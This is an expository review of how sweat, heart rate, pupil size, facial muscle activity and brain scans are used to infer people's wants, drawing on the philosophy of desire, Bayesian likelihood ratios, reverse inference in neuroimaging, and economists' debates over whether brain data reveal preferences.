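# Physiological, affective and neural signals as evidence of what a person wants

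## What are these signals, and what is it to want something?

When something matters to a person, their palms sweat slightly, their heart slows or speeds up, their pupils widen, small muscles in their face contract, and their brain activity changes. Psychologists, market researchers and developers of AI systems record these responses to infer what the person wants. A *signal* is a measured bodily, facial, ocular or neural response from which someone infers something about a person. A *want* is any state that inclines a person towards some outcome, so the word covers both desires and preferences. The older method is *self-report*, in which people say, or mark on a scale, what they feel or want. Signals and self-reports sometimes disagree, and the central question is what signals can add to self-reports and whether they can ever take precedence over them.

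Suppose a viewer watches an advertisement for a chocolate bar and afterwards calls the advertisement dull. While it played, electrodes on the viewer's palm recorded a rise in skin conductance, and a brain scanner recorded more activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards. These observations don't settle what the viewer wants. They may want the chocolate and have found the advertisement tedious, or they may crave chocolate and wish they didn't. It is also possible that a loud noise startled them, raising their skin conductance, and that the striatum was responding to the music.

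The viewer is invented, but stated liking and these two signals can diverge in real data. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) tested 37 advertisements on 277 people in four groups: 186 answered questions, 29 wore sensors for skin, heart and gaze, 33 had their brains scanned and 29 had their brainwaves recorded. For 26 of the advertisements, the team correlated the average responses, using the coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Liking correlated at .12 with skin conductance and at −.03 with activity in the ventral striatum. The two signals barely correlated with each other (−.08). These are averages over advertisements, drawn largely from different people, so they don't show whether any one viewer's stated liking differed from their bodily signals. With only 26 advertisements, a correlation had to reach about .39 to be statistically significant,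 so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

*Beyond Self-Report* (Bell, Vogt and colleagues, 2018), a review partly funded by a company that one of its authors founded, describes a scanning study that matches the invented case more closely. Participants said they liked environmentally friendly products more than ordinary ones, but reward-related brain regions responded more strongly to advertisements for the ordinary ones. Bell and colleagues suggest that participants overstated their liking for green products because it is respectable to like them. That may be right, but the participants may instead have sincerely cared about the environment and found the ordinary products more tempting, in which case neither measurement was wrong.

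### How the sensors work

Several of the bodily signals depend on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, glands and other organs mostly without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for exertion or danger, and its parasympathetic branch slows the body down again. *Approaches, Applications, and Challenges in Physiological Emotion Recognition* (Can, Mahesh and André, 2023) describes the common sensors and the disturbances that affect them, as do Bell and colleagues.

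| Signal | What the sensor records | What produces the response | Speed | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | How easily a small current passes through the skin, usually of the palm | Sweat glands under sympathetic control | A few seconds after the event | Heat, humidity, caffeine, nicotine, medication, time of day, exercise |
| Heart rate | The heart's electrical activity, or blood volume under the skin by reflected light | Both autonomic branches | Beat by beat | Breathing, age, fitness, medication, movement |
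| Heart rate variability | Differences in the intervals between beats | Both autonomic branches, coupled to breathing | At least a few minutes of recording | Breathing, blood pressure regulation, fitness |
| Pupil size | An infrared camera's image of the eye | Autonomic control of the iris | Many readings a second | Brightness, mental effort, surprise |
| Facial muscle activity (electromyography) | Electrical impulses over the cheek and brow | Smiling and frowning muscles, including contractions too small to see | Over 100 readings a second | Speech, fatigue, body movement, electrode position, posed smiles |
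| Video coding of expressions | Images of the face, scored by a trained coder or by software | Visible facial movement | Frame by frame | Lighting, head position, posed or suppressed expressions |
| Voice | Loudness and other properties of speech | Air pressure below the larynx, which affects how the vocal folds open and close | As the person speaks | Anything that alters breathing |
| Gaze | Infrared light reflected from the cornea | Eye movements and the pauses between them | Up to 1,000 readings a second | Colour, size and position of objects, the task in hand, glasses, make-up |
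| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage at the scalp | Large groups of neurons active in synchrony | Milliseconds | Blinks, muscle and heart activity, electrical interference |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Magnetic changes that depend on oxygen in the blood | Extra blood flow to active brain tissue | About 2 to 5 seconds | Head movement |

Sweat glands respond mainly to the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, so skin conductance is a fairly direct measure of sympathetic activity. The pulse is a less direct measure because the heart responds to both the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches. A faster pulse can mean more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity, or both. A slower pulse does not necessarily mean boredom, since the heart typically slows for a while when a person takes in something new or striking.

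Researchers use heart rate variability to try to separate the two influences, often treating it as an index of parasympathetic control. Laborde, Mosley and Thayer (2017), in *Heart Rate Variability and Cardiac Vagal Tone in Psychophysiological Research*, warn that it is much easier to collect than to interpret. One reason is that breathing changes the timing of heartbeats and also responds to social and emotional situations. Quintana and Heathers (2014), in *Considerations in the assessment of heart rate variability in biobehavioral research*, ask whether some apparent effects of an experiment on the heart are really effects on respiration. The measure also needs minutes of data, so researchers can't learn much from it about a single scene in a thirty-second advertisement.

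EEG follows changes in brain activity within milliseconds but gives only a rough idea of where they arose. fMRI locates activity to within a few millimetres, but it tracks blood rather than the firing of neurons, and the blood takes seconds to respond. Even a precise location doesn't show which mental process is occurring. For example, researchers have linked the amygdala, a small structure involved in emotion, to both reward and disgust (Chan, Boksem and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Signals of Video Advertisement Liking*).

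People can also interfere with some signals more easily than with others. Studies reviewed by Can and colleagues found that when people hide an emotion by keeping a straight face, their facial activity falls while their sympathetic activity, including blood pressure, rises. The emotion they report stays the same, so their own account would reveal an emotion that a camera alone would miss.

### Arousal and valence

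*Arousal* is how activated a person is, and *valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. The psychologist James Russell's circumplex model treats them as two axes at right angles, so terror and elation can have the same arousal but opposite valence. Skin conductance tracks arousal but gives little indication of valence.

Early research on the pupil had this problem. In the 1960s, investigators reported that pupils widened at pleasant sights and narrowed at unpleasant ones, and marketers began using pupil size to measure preference. Later experiments found that pupils widened for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures when the pictures were equally arousing. In *Objective Measures of Emotion Related to Brand Attitude*, skin conductance was slightly higher for disliked brand names than for liked ones (3.58 versus 3.48 microsiemens).

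In *Measuring Neural Arousal for Advertisements and Its Relationship With Advertising Success*, Eijlers, Boksem and Smidts (2020) took more care than most to isolate arousal. They showed 31 students 100 standard photographs, in equal numbers of pleasant and calm, pleasant and arousing, unpleasant and calm, and unpleasant and arousing. EEG activity in the alpha band (7 to 12 cycles a second) was lower for the arousing pictures, but they found no comparably reliable pattern for valence. They then used the arousal pattern, calibrated separately for each student, to score 150 print advertisements, and compared the scores with ratings from a panel of 1,260 Dutch adults.

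The more arousing advertisements were more noticeable to the panel (*r* = .20) but less liked (*r* = −.26). Much of the dislike came from 22 advertisements with odd treatments of the human body, such as one hand peeling the skin off the other like a glove. Without those, the correlation with liking shrank to −.13 and was no longer significant. So the study gives no reason to think that arousing advertisements generally put people off, but it doesn't support treating arousal as a sign of approval either.

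Facial muscle activity is a better measure of valence, since the cheek muscle that produces a smile and the brow muscle that produces a frown usually respond to different things. Some researchers also look for valence in the balance of EEG activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, because positive feeling often goes with relatively more activity on the left. But Venkatraman and colleagues note another interpretation, that the left-sided activity reflects a tendency to approach something whether or not the feeling is pleasant. If so, the measure may be closer to wanting than to enjoyment.

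### Three fields that use them

Psychophysiology tries to infer mental processes and states, such as attention, effort, stress and emotion, from bodily responses. Its work on skin conductance goes back to the late nineteenth century. In an early dispute, William James held that bodily changes come before an emotion and give it its character. Walter Cannon replied that quite different emotions can produce the same bodily response, such as a faster pulse. If he was right, better sensors would not make it possible to identify an emotion from the pulse. Paul Ekman and colleagues later reported distinct bodily patterns for different emotions. According to Can and colleagues, the theories now most in favour hold that a person first appraises how an event bears on their goals, and the bodily response follows from that appraisal. On these theories, signals have some connection with what a person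 wants, although the same response could occur whether an event advances a goal or threatens it.

Affective computing, which the computer scientist Rosalind Picard proposed in 1997, aims to build systems that recognise, interpret and respond to human emotions. KeAi's *Systematic review of multimodal physiological signals from wearable sensors for affective computing* (2025), a publisher's summary of work by two researchers at Tsinghua University, describes a move from faces and voices to wearable devices. Most of the emotional labels in the data still come from self-report, usually from a few dozen people. Neuromarketing measures brain and body responses to advertisements, products and prices, and tries to infer attention, emotion, memory and how much a person values what is on offer. Consumer researchers were already using physiological measures in the 1960s, but the field took its present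 form over the past two decades. *The Neuroscience of Marketing* (Pradeep, Sathya Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a complement to surveys and interviews. The usual argument for it is that asking viewers to stop and reflect may disturb the reactions being studied.

### What a desire might be

Researchers in all three fields infer emotion, attention or value more readily than wanting, and philosophers disagree about what wanting is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make tea, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it and judges it a good idea. The main theories differ over which of these makes her state a desire and which only tend to accompany it.

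On the most widely held theory, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) describes an account of this kind, which identifies desire by how it functions alongside belief and not by any particular feeling. On this theory, a bodily signal can be evidence of a desire if it goes with readiness to act, but the viewer's sweating palm isn't part of the desire. Whether they want the chocolate depends on whether they would reach for it if it were on the table. Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player raises a problem for the theory. The player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and anxiety then disposes them to serve in just that way, even though they don't want to double fault. Some action theorists answer that a desire must have the *function* of producing action, which the player's belief lacks.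 Desires that no action could satisfy, such as wishing one had never been born, are another problem, and action theorists may have to class these as mere wishes.

The main alternative view is that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. On this view, measures of valence are much more relevant, and a smile whenever the outcome appears would be fairly direct evidence of desire. But the experimenter would have to present the right outcome, since a viewer who frowns at an advertisement for chocolate might still be delighted by the chocolate. Critics argue that satisfying a desire typically causes pleasure, so pleasure cannot be the desire itself. Another difficulty is that changes in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, can separate motivation towards a reward from enjoyment of it.

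Other philosophers connect desire with the good. In the simplest version, to want something is to believe it is good, and the obvious way to find out what someone believes is to ask them. David Lewis argued that one precise form of this idea is inconsistent with standard decision theory, because rational beliefs and rational desires do not change in the same way in response to new information. Stampe and Graham Oddie prefer to say that a desired thing *appears* good, much as a stick in water appears bent to someone who knows it is straight. Signals could be more useful on this view, because something could still appear good to a person who sincerely denies that it is. But we would need an argument that a widened pupil is evidence of such an appearance. Both versions have trouble explaining rats, which seem to want to get away from cats, although it is doubtful that they represent anything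 as good. T. M. Scanlon makes a related proposal about attention, that a person desires something, in one sense, when the thought of it keeps returning in a favourable light. Gaze can show where a person is looking, but not whether they think favourably of what they see.

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire is the one best suited to brain scanning. *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) describes action, pleasure and reward as the three faces of desire and argues that reward is the essential one. Schroeder understands reward as a kind of unconscious learning in which certain outcomes strengthen the tendencies that led to them. In his view, to desire an outcome is to use a representation of it to drive that learning. The brain's dopamine-releasing reward system carries out the learning, and action and pleasure are normal effects of desire. Carolyn Morillo also appeals to this system but identifies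 its activity with pleasure. But some drugs produce pleasure without acting through the system, and rats without it still seem to enjoy tastes.

If Schroeder is right, activity in the ventral striatum, a main target of dopamine, is closer to the desire itself than a smile or a purchase is. But an fMRI scan still would not settle what the viewer wants, because it measures oxygen in the blood, not learning, and increased activity there does not identify the outcome that the brain is treating as a reward. It could be the chocolate, the tune or an actor's face. Many philosophers also find the theory hard to accept, because it allows a creature to desire sunny days without ever feeling glad of one or doing anything to bring one about.

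According to holistic theories, a creature has a desire if it has enough of the usual features, rather than any particular one, though nobody has said exactly how many are enough. On these theories, a signal is one piece of evidence among several, and most careful researchers treat it that way. The theories also account well for cases where a feature varies in strength but the desire does not seem to. A parent's urge to help a child may be weaker when the parent is sleepy, and some harms to the child may upset the parent more than others that are just as serious, yet it would be odd to conclude that the parent's desire for the child's welfare kept changing. A momentary reading from a palm or a scanner can fluctuate in the same way. When such a reading should count as evidence at all is a separate question, which depends on how often it occurs with and without the want.

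### Urges, preferences, choices, goals and endorsed wants

Even with a theory of desire, "what the viewer wants" can refer to several things. A craving for chocolate during the advertisement is an *urge*. Philosophers call a desire *occurrent* while it is affecting the person's mind, and urges are the clearest examples. Most of the sensors in the table are best suited to occurrent desires, since they record what is happening over milliseconds or seconds.

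A *preference* is comparative. The viewer may like chocolate a lot and still prefer an orange, so a response to chocolate alone doesn't reveal a preference. Decision theorists can use gambles to derive strengths of preference from comparisons. Suppose someone ranks an orange above chocolate and chocolate above nothing, and is indifferent between chocolate for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the orange and a 30% chance of nothing. If nothing scores 0 and the orange scores 1, chocolate scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Skin conductance, measured in microsiemens, can't be read this way. A response twice as large doesn't mean that the person wants the thing twice as much, unless someone has first shown that the two scales match.

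A *choice* is an event, such as the viewer buying the bar or leaving it. Choices are attractive to predict because they are easy to observe, but they depend on beliefs, prices and the shop's stock as well as on preferences. For example, someone who picks up the wrong bar by mistake has chosen it without preferring it.

A *goal* can last for months. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months but isn't thinking about them for most of that time. A desire is called *standing* while it has no effect on the mind, and a sensor may then have nothing to detect. Some philosophers say standing desires are only dispositions to form desires. On either view, a single flat reading is poor evidence that Ben has lost interest in skates.

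An *endorsed* want is one that the person, on reflection, accepts as a want to act on. The viewer may crave chocolate but have a long-standing goal of eating less sugar, and so want not to act on the craving. Harry Frankfurt treated desires about one's own desires as central to being a person, though they do not always require deep reflection. Someone may want to resist an urge to shout at a noisy drunk only to avoid having stones thrown at the window. Two viewers with the same craving, one content with it and the other trying to give up sugar, could show much the same rise in skin conductance. A researcher would have to ask them, or watch what they do about sugar over the following months, to tell them apart.

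## When does a bodily response count as evidence of a want?

A bodily response is evidence of a want if it is more probable when a person has the want than when they lack it. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong the evidence is:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | want) ÷ P(signal | no want)

The upright bar means "given". If 90% of viewers who want chocolate sweat during a chocolate advertisement, and so do 90% of viewers who don't, the ratio is 1 and the sweating is no evidence either way. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the viewer wants chocolate, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that they don't.

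Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the effect of the evidence on someone who already had an opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Suppose a *decoder*, a statistical model that maps signals to a predicted state, sorts viewers into those who want the chocolate and those who don't. It gives a positive result for 80% of the people who want the chocolate (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 80% of those who don't (its specificity). The other 20% of those who don't want it get a false alarm, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If the probability that a viewer wants the chocolate is 50% before the result (the *prior*), a positive result raises the odds from 1 to 4, which is a probability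 of 80%. If the prior is 10%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of about 31%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 viewers want the chocolate. The decoder correctly picks out 80 of them, but it also picks out 180 of the 900 who don't want it. Although it is right about 80% of viewers overall, it is wrong about 180 of the 260 it picks out.

### Adding the person's own words

The same calculation can include a self-report. Suppose the viewer says they want the chocolate, and people who want it are nine times as likely to say so as people who don't. With a prior of 50%, the report raises the probability to 90%. Then the decoder gives a negative result, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1/4. The odds fall from 9 to 2.25, and the probability to about 69%. The negative result is a reason to be less confident in the report, but the viewer probably still wants the chocolate. The negative result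 would bring the probability below 50% only if its likelihood ratio were below 1/9. If the decoder's sensitivity and specificity were equal, both would have to be above 90%.

People sometimes lie about what they want, but their sincere reports can also be wrong. They sometimes invent reasons for what they did and believe them (confabulation), or defend an option they rejected after an experimenter has secretly swapped it for the one they chose (choice blindness).

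Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the report and the signal are independent given the want. Among people who have the want, knowing what someone said must not help to predict their signal, and the same must hold among people who lack it. This is often false. Suppose some viewers who don't want chocolate say they do because the advertisement's music has put them in a good mood, and the music also affects the signal. The decoder might then give a false alarm for 60% of these viewers instead of 20%. If it still detects 80% of the viewers who want chocolate and say so, a negative result has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 1/2, and the probability falls from 90% to about 82% instead of 69%. A positive result raises it from 90% to about 92% instead of about 97%.

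The signal is more useful when its errors and the report's errors have different causes. If the false reports come from politeness, and politeness does not affect the signal, the original ratios may be about right. But a decoder trained on other people's reports may have learned any biases those reports share.

Ratios also vary between people. A pattern that holds on average in a group may fit a particular person badly. Chandler (2025) calls this the group-to-individual problem in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*. Researchers can avoid it by training the decoder on the person they want to use it on.

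### Reasoning from a brain region to a mental state

To calculate a likelihood ratio, a researcher needs to know how often the response occurs without the want. Many brain-scanning experiments don't measure this. Researchers put people into a mental state and record which brain regions become active, so they learn the probability of the activity given the state. *Reverse inference* means inferring the state from the activity. People do this in everyday life when they take a smile to mean amusement, although Chandler points out that people also smile under stress.

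In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack described an "epidemic" of researchers inferring mental states from activity in particular brain regions. In one study he discusses, the striatum of mother rats was more active while they suckled their pups than after a dose of cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. That conclusion doesn't follow deductively, because things other than reward may also activate the striatum. But activity in a region can still make a mental state more probable, and how much more depends on how selectively the region responds.

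Poldrack estimated how much activity in Broca's area raises the probability that a task involves language. Researchers associate this region, on the left side of the brain, with language. He used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, so activity there raises a 50% prior to 69% and a 10% prior to about 20%. By a common convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. The ratio also varied with the size of the region, from 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide to 1.7 for a cube 40 millimetres wide.

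In 2011, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to *The New York Times* to object to an article that treated activity in the insula, a fold deep in the brain, as a sign that people love their iPhones. They argued that a brain region rarely corresponds to a single mental state, and that studies of decision making link the insula more often to negative emotions than to positive ones.

Florian Hutzler later argued that reverse inference can work well within a known task. For example, the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain, responds to both faces and written words, but if an experiment shows only words, faces cannot explain the activity. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis and added that he had never called reverse inference wholly fallacious. He objected that researchers seldom use it in such restricted settings and mostly turn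 to it when they don't know what to expect. Reverse inference is harder with advertisements because a single one may contain faces, words, music, jokes and a product.

Larger databases make likelihood ratios easier to estimate, but don't make brain regions more selective. In *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, Cao and Reimann (2020) imagine a researcher who finds activity at one point in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, while people look at packages with attractive models on them. Cao and Reimann looked up that point in Neurosynth, a database of more than 14,000 papers, which gave a probability of 0.70 for "reward", but 0.84 for "autobiographical memory" and 0.79 for "mentalizing", or thinking about what is in someone's mind. Neurosynth assumes a prior of 50% for every term, so 0.70 for reward corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3. It also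 counts terms in papers' abstracts, which are an imperfect guide to what went on in participants' minds.

Cao and Reimann suggest that the researcher could rule out memory because the experiment includes no memory task. That doesn't seem like enough, since a familiar package can remind someone of the last time they bought it. Their proposal for ruling out mentalizing is better. The researcher would check whether the other regions usually active during mentalizing were active too.

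Pattern decoders use activity across many parts of the brain at once, so they can distinguish states that activate the same region. Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, trained one on tens of thousands of brain maps and tested it on a study left out of its training data. It did better than chance for 92% of the 51 concepts tested. But it confused perceiving emotion with perceiving faces, because most experiments on emotion show people faces. It also identified face recognition mainly from activity related to the right hand, which participants commonly used to answer. A decoder of wanting could make similar mistakes, for instance by detecting that someone was about to press a "buy" button.

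Narrower decoders can be very accurate at telling apart a few pictures or tasks, but *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* warns that there is little evidence that they work with new laboratories, experimental designs and groups of people. Weiskopf (2021) argues in *What Decoding Can't Do* that activity can reliably indicate a mental state without helping to produce it. A reliable indicator may be enough for a marketer, as long as the conditions in which it was reliable continue to hold. Someone who claims to have found the brain's mechanism for wanting also needs evidence that the activity helps produce wanting. In one study that Weiskopf cites, researchers could decode the processing of rewards and punishments from 30% of the small volumes into which the scanner divides the brain, and it is unlikely that all of them exist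 to carry out that processing.

### The object problem

Even a response that reliably accompanies wanting may leave it unclear what the person wants, which is called the *object problem*. A want has an object, such as eating chocolate or having an advertisement end, but an electrode on the palm records only that something mattered. The researcher has to infer the object from what was on the screen.

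Research on pain shows how easily people can misinterpret a bodily response. Painful heat activates a set of brain regions that many researchers called the "pain matrix". But *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (Mouraux and Iannetti, 2018) reports that painless sounds and touches produce very similar responses if they are equally striking. Even people born without the ability to feel pain show almost the same pattern. Much of the response therefore seems to occur because something caught the person's attention. According to *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, autonomic measures can also vary with other states that accompany pain, such as fear.

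Mouraux and Iannetti recommend comparing pain with painless experiences that are just as unpleasant, striking and relevant to behaviour. Similarly, a researcher could compare the chocolate advertisement with a film that was as lively and enjoyable but showed nothing to eat. If the researcher also varied the tune and the actors, and the response still depended on whether chocolate was shown, there would be much better reason to think the response was directed at the chocolate.

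Even then, a measure of arousal would leave it uncertain whether the viewer wants the chocolate or wants to avoid it. The viewer may also want it only under certain conditions, such as if it is free or after dinner. They can say this in one sentence, whereas an experimenter would have to vary the price and the hour and measure the response each time. The experimenter can also measure responses only to the options they think to present.

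*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) avoided much of the difficulty of interpreting a bodily response. The researchers scanned people who were looking at pictures of 100 snacks, then unexpectedly asked them to choose between 50 pairs of the same snacks. Each picture made it clear which snack the person was responding to, and the later choices showed which snacks they preferred. For just over half of the participants, the scans predicted the choices better than chance. But the result only concerns which of two snacks a person will take in a laboratory that day, and a craving for chocolate can matter to someone in many other ways.

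### The criterion problem

Researchers face a further difficulty when they try to show that a decoder is more accurate than the person it is meant to read. Their choice of *criterion*, the outcome against which they train or judge the decoder, limits what they can show.

1. Researchers train a decoder by adjusting it until its outputs match a criterion, which is usually a set of ratings or choices.
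2. They then measure its accuracy by how often it matches the same kind of rating or choice in new cases.
3. If the criterion is a report, every disagreement between decoder and report therefore counts as the decoder's error, including those in which the report was wrong.
4. So a high score can show that the decoder is a good substitute for the report, but not that it is better than the report.
5. To show that it is better, researchers need an independent outcome, such as a later choice, regret or reflective endorsement.

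If 90 out of 100 people report their wants correctly, a perfect decoder would match only 90% of the reports, while a worthless decoder that copied the reports would match 100%. Mouraux and Iannetti make the same point about pain, arguing that the only way to test another measure of how much pain someone feels is to compare it with what people say.

A decoder may be more accurate than the reports it learned from. If people make occasional random mistakes when rating things, the mistakes will tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, and the decoder may learn the underlying relation. But it won't correct a bias that everyone shares. If most participants overstate their liking for environmentally friendly products, the decoder will learn to overstate it too. Even when a decoder is more accurate than the reports, researchers need other evidence to find that out.

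The independent outcomes have problems too. A later choice depends on prices and beliefs as well as wants, and regret depends partly on how things turned out. People usually have to express endorsement in words, so a researcher who uses it to overrule a report is often preferring one of the person's statements to another. That can be reasonable, for example if the later statement came after more thought or better information, but the signal then gets its authority from the person's own considered account.

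*The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes* (Löfberg, Harp and colleagues, 2026), a study of alcohol dependence, provides an example of an independent test. It used a brain decoder that Koban, Wager and Kober had earlier trained on people's ratings of their cravings. Kober also worked on the new study. Löfberg and colleagues applied the decoder to scans of 39 people at the end of a treatment trial in Sweden and followed them for 12 weeks, during which 30 relapsed into heavy drinking. At the best cut-off, 20 of the 30 who relapsed had a high score (a sensitivity of 66.7%), as did 2 of the 9 who didn't (a specificity of 77.8%). A high score was therefore three times as likely among those who relapsed as among those who didn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.

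A high score raised the probability of relapse from the group's overall 77% to 91%, and a low score lowered it to 59%. These figures probably overstate the score's accuracy, because the team chose the cut-off using the same 39 people. Still, the score also predicted a blood marker of alcohol use, so a decoder trained on words predicted something that didn't depend on words. But it predicted drinking, and someone who relapses after weeks of treatment may have acted on a want that they reject.

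### What a signal adds

For anyone who can ask the person directly, the useful measure is a signal's *incremental validity*, which is how much it improves a prediction that already uses the person's report and other easily obtained information. A signal can predict relapse quite well and still have no incremental validity if it only provides information the patient has already given.

Löfberg and colleagues also had a craving questionnaire from the time of the scan. On its own, it narrowly failed to predict relapse at the usual level of significance. When they put the questionnaire and the brain score into one model, the brain score's effect weakened and was no longer significant. They still conclude that the brain score contains information that the reports lack, because adding the questionnaire to a model with the brain score did not improve it. To support that conclusion, they would need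 to test whether adding the brain score improves a model that already includes the questionnaire. With 39 people, it would be hard to get a clear answer either way.

*Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed an experiment in which people saw 20 consumer goods in a brain scanner and later chose between every pair. Brain activity accounted for the choices barely as well as price and quality ratings, which are easier to collect, but the two together did better than either alone. This suggests that the scans contained additional information, although the study fitted existing choices and did not predict new ones. It also found a great deal of measurement error, which makes the relation between brain activity and choice look weaker than it is, so better scanners might add more.

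A fair test would also compare the signal with reports that have been corrected for known biases. Smith and colleagues note that people answering economists' hypothetical questions tend to overstate how much they would pay and to favour options that seem virtuous. Economists sometimes adjust the answers using the known relation between hypothetical and real choices. A signal that improves on the raw answers may not improve on the adjusted ones. Smith and colleagues did not test whether brain activity added anything to reports.

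### Can imperfect measures correct one another?

The history of the thermometer suggests a way around the criterion problem. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust early thermometers because the readings agreed with touch in obvious cases. Later, they used thermometers to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to a hand that has been in hot water, but a thermometer shows that the temperature is the same. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists improved their measurements in this way without having an infallible standard. In the nineteenth century, for example, Victor Regnault favoured air thermometers partly because their readings agreed even when the instruments were built differently, whereas the readings of mercury thermometers varied with the type of glass.

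Cao and Reimann similarly recommend that consumer researchers combine scans with databases, questionnaires and behaviour, so that each method can make up for the weaknesses of the others. Used this way, even a measure calibrated on people's reports can help correct those reports. If a brain score, a blood test and a spouse's account all indicated a strong craving, a patient's denial would become less credible, even though none of the three is reliable alone.

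Agreement among several measures is evidence of a want only if they measure the same thing and their errors have different causes. A loud noise can change skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size together, so agreement among the three may show only that the person was aroused. In Venkatraman and colleagues' advertising data, skin conductance and activity in the ventral striatum hardly correlated, which gives little reason to think that both measured how much people wanted the product.

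Thermometer makers also had melting ice and boiling water, which provided nearly the same temperatures every time. Researchers have few such fixed points for wants. Severe thirst might serve for wanting water, but it is hard to think of anything similar for wanting to change career. Convergence also seems better suited to urges than to endorsed wants. A thermometer reading can correct someone who calls lukewarm water hot, but a person who learns that their brain responds strongly to chocolate can accept the finding and still reject the want. That rejection is part of what the researcher is trying to discover.

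### The dispute among economists

Some economists doubt that brain data can bear on preferences. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, argued that much behaviour results from automatic and emotional processes that people have little conscious access to, and that studying the brain could therefore improve economic theory. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, replied that economic models are about choices. When an economist says that someone prefers an orange to chocolate, the economist means that the person would choose the orange. The model doesn't describe how the brain arrives at that choice, so no discovery about the brain can refute it.

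A commentary on Econlib (2006) accepts the principle that results in one field cannot contradict a field that studies something else. For example, a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to settling the matter by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that economists already use evidence other than choices, because their standard theory has content that no choice could reveal.

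Smith and colleagues, including the economists Douglas Bernheim and Colin Camerer, offer a reply consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's definition. If a preference is what someone would choose, anything that predicts the choice is evidence of the preference, whether an answer to a question or a pattern of blood flow. Smith and colleagues call this approach "non-choice revealed preference" and intend it for cases where economists have no suitable choices to observe, such as when estimating how much people value an unspoilt coastline.

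Critics object that nobody can check such predictions if the choice never takes place. Smith and colleagues answer that economists routinely extrapolate to unobserved cases, and that success across a wide range of checkable cases can justify confidence in a method. This is a fair answer in principle, but their experiment covered only snacks, which are very different from coastlines.

Their reply also does not refute one of Gul and Pesendorfer's points. If preference is defined by choice, a scan may help predict what someone would choose, but it can't show that they chose something they didn't prefer. A researcher who says the viewer bought the chocolate without really wanting it must be using another account of wanting, perhaps one based on pleasure or reward. They would have to defend that account by argument, since the scan can't show that it is right.

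## How well do sweat, heartbeat and facial expression reveal what someone likes?

Researchers have mostly used sweat, heartbeat and facial expression to identify emotions, and less often to predict choices. The emotion research is still relevant to preferences, because a decoder that can't distinguish pleasure from fear is unlikely to distinguish a liked product from a disliked one.

### Do emotions have bodily fingerprints?

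Researchers still disagree, as James and Cannon did, about whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, compared two hypotheses by combining 202 studies that induced emotions in healthy adults and measured heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, skin conductance and similar responses. According to the *fingerprint hypothesis*, episodes of anger vary a little but share a pattern that distinguishes them from fear or sadness. Under the *population hypothesis*, people apply the word "anger" to a varied collection of episodes. Shouting in anger and freezing in anger place different demands on the heart and lungs, so the body should respond differently in each case.

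Emotions did affect the body, with average increases in 59.4% of the measures. But the pattern of changes didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a good deal within each emotion. For 54% of the average effects, at least 30% of the variation in results came from real differences between studies rather than chance. The method of inducing the emotion, such as showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of this variation. The effects shrank when Siegel and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

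Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, reviewed 134 publications and came to a more favourable conclusion, finding considerable differences between emotions after dividing them into subtypes. For example, the heart speeds up when people are disgusted by contamination and slows down when they are disgusted by mutilation. It speeds up in sadness with crying and slows down in sadness without it. Anger and fear both raise the heart rate, but the resistance of the blood vessels rises in anger and, among the emotions reviewed, falls only in fear.

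The two reviews differ partly because they combined the studies' results differently. Kreibig recorded the direction of each change but not its size, so a tiny rise counted as much as a large one. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* explains that the test for anger was whether a majority of studies found a change in the same direction. Such a majority can arise by chance, since five studies that each reported a rise or a fall at random would always produce one. Siegel and colleagues averaged the sizes of the effects and measured how much the studies disagreed.

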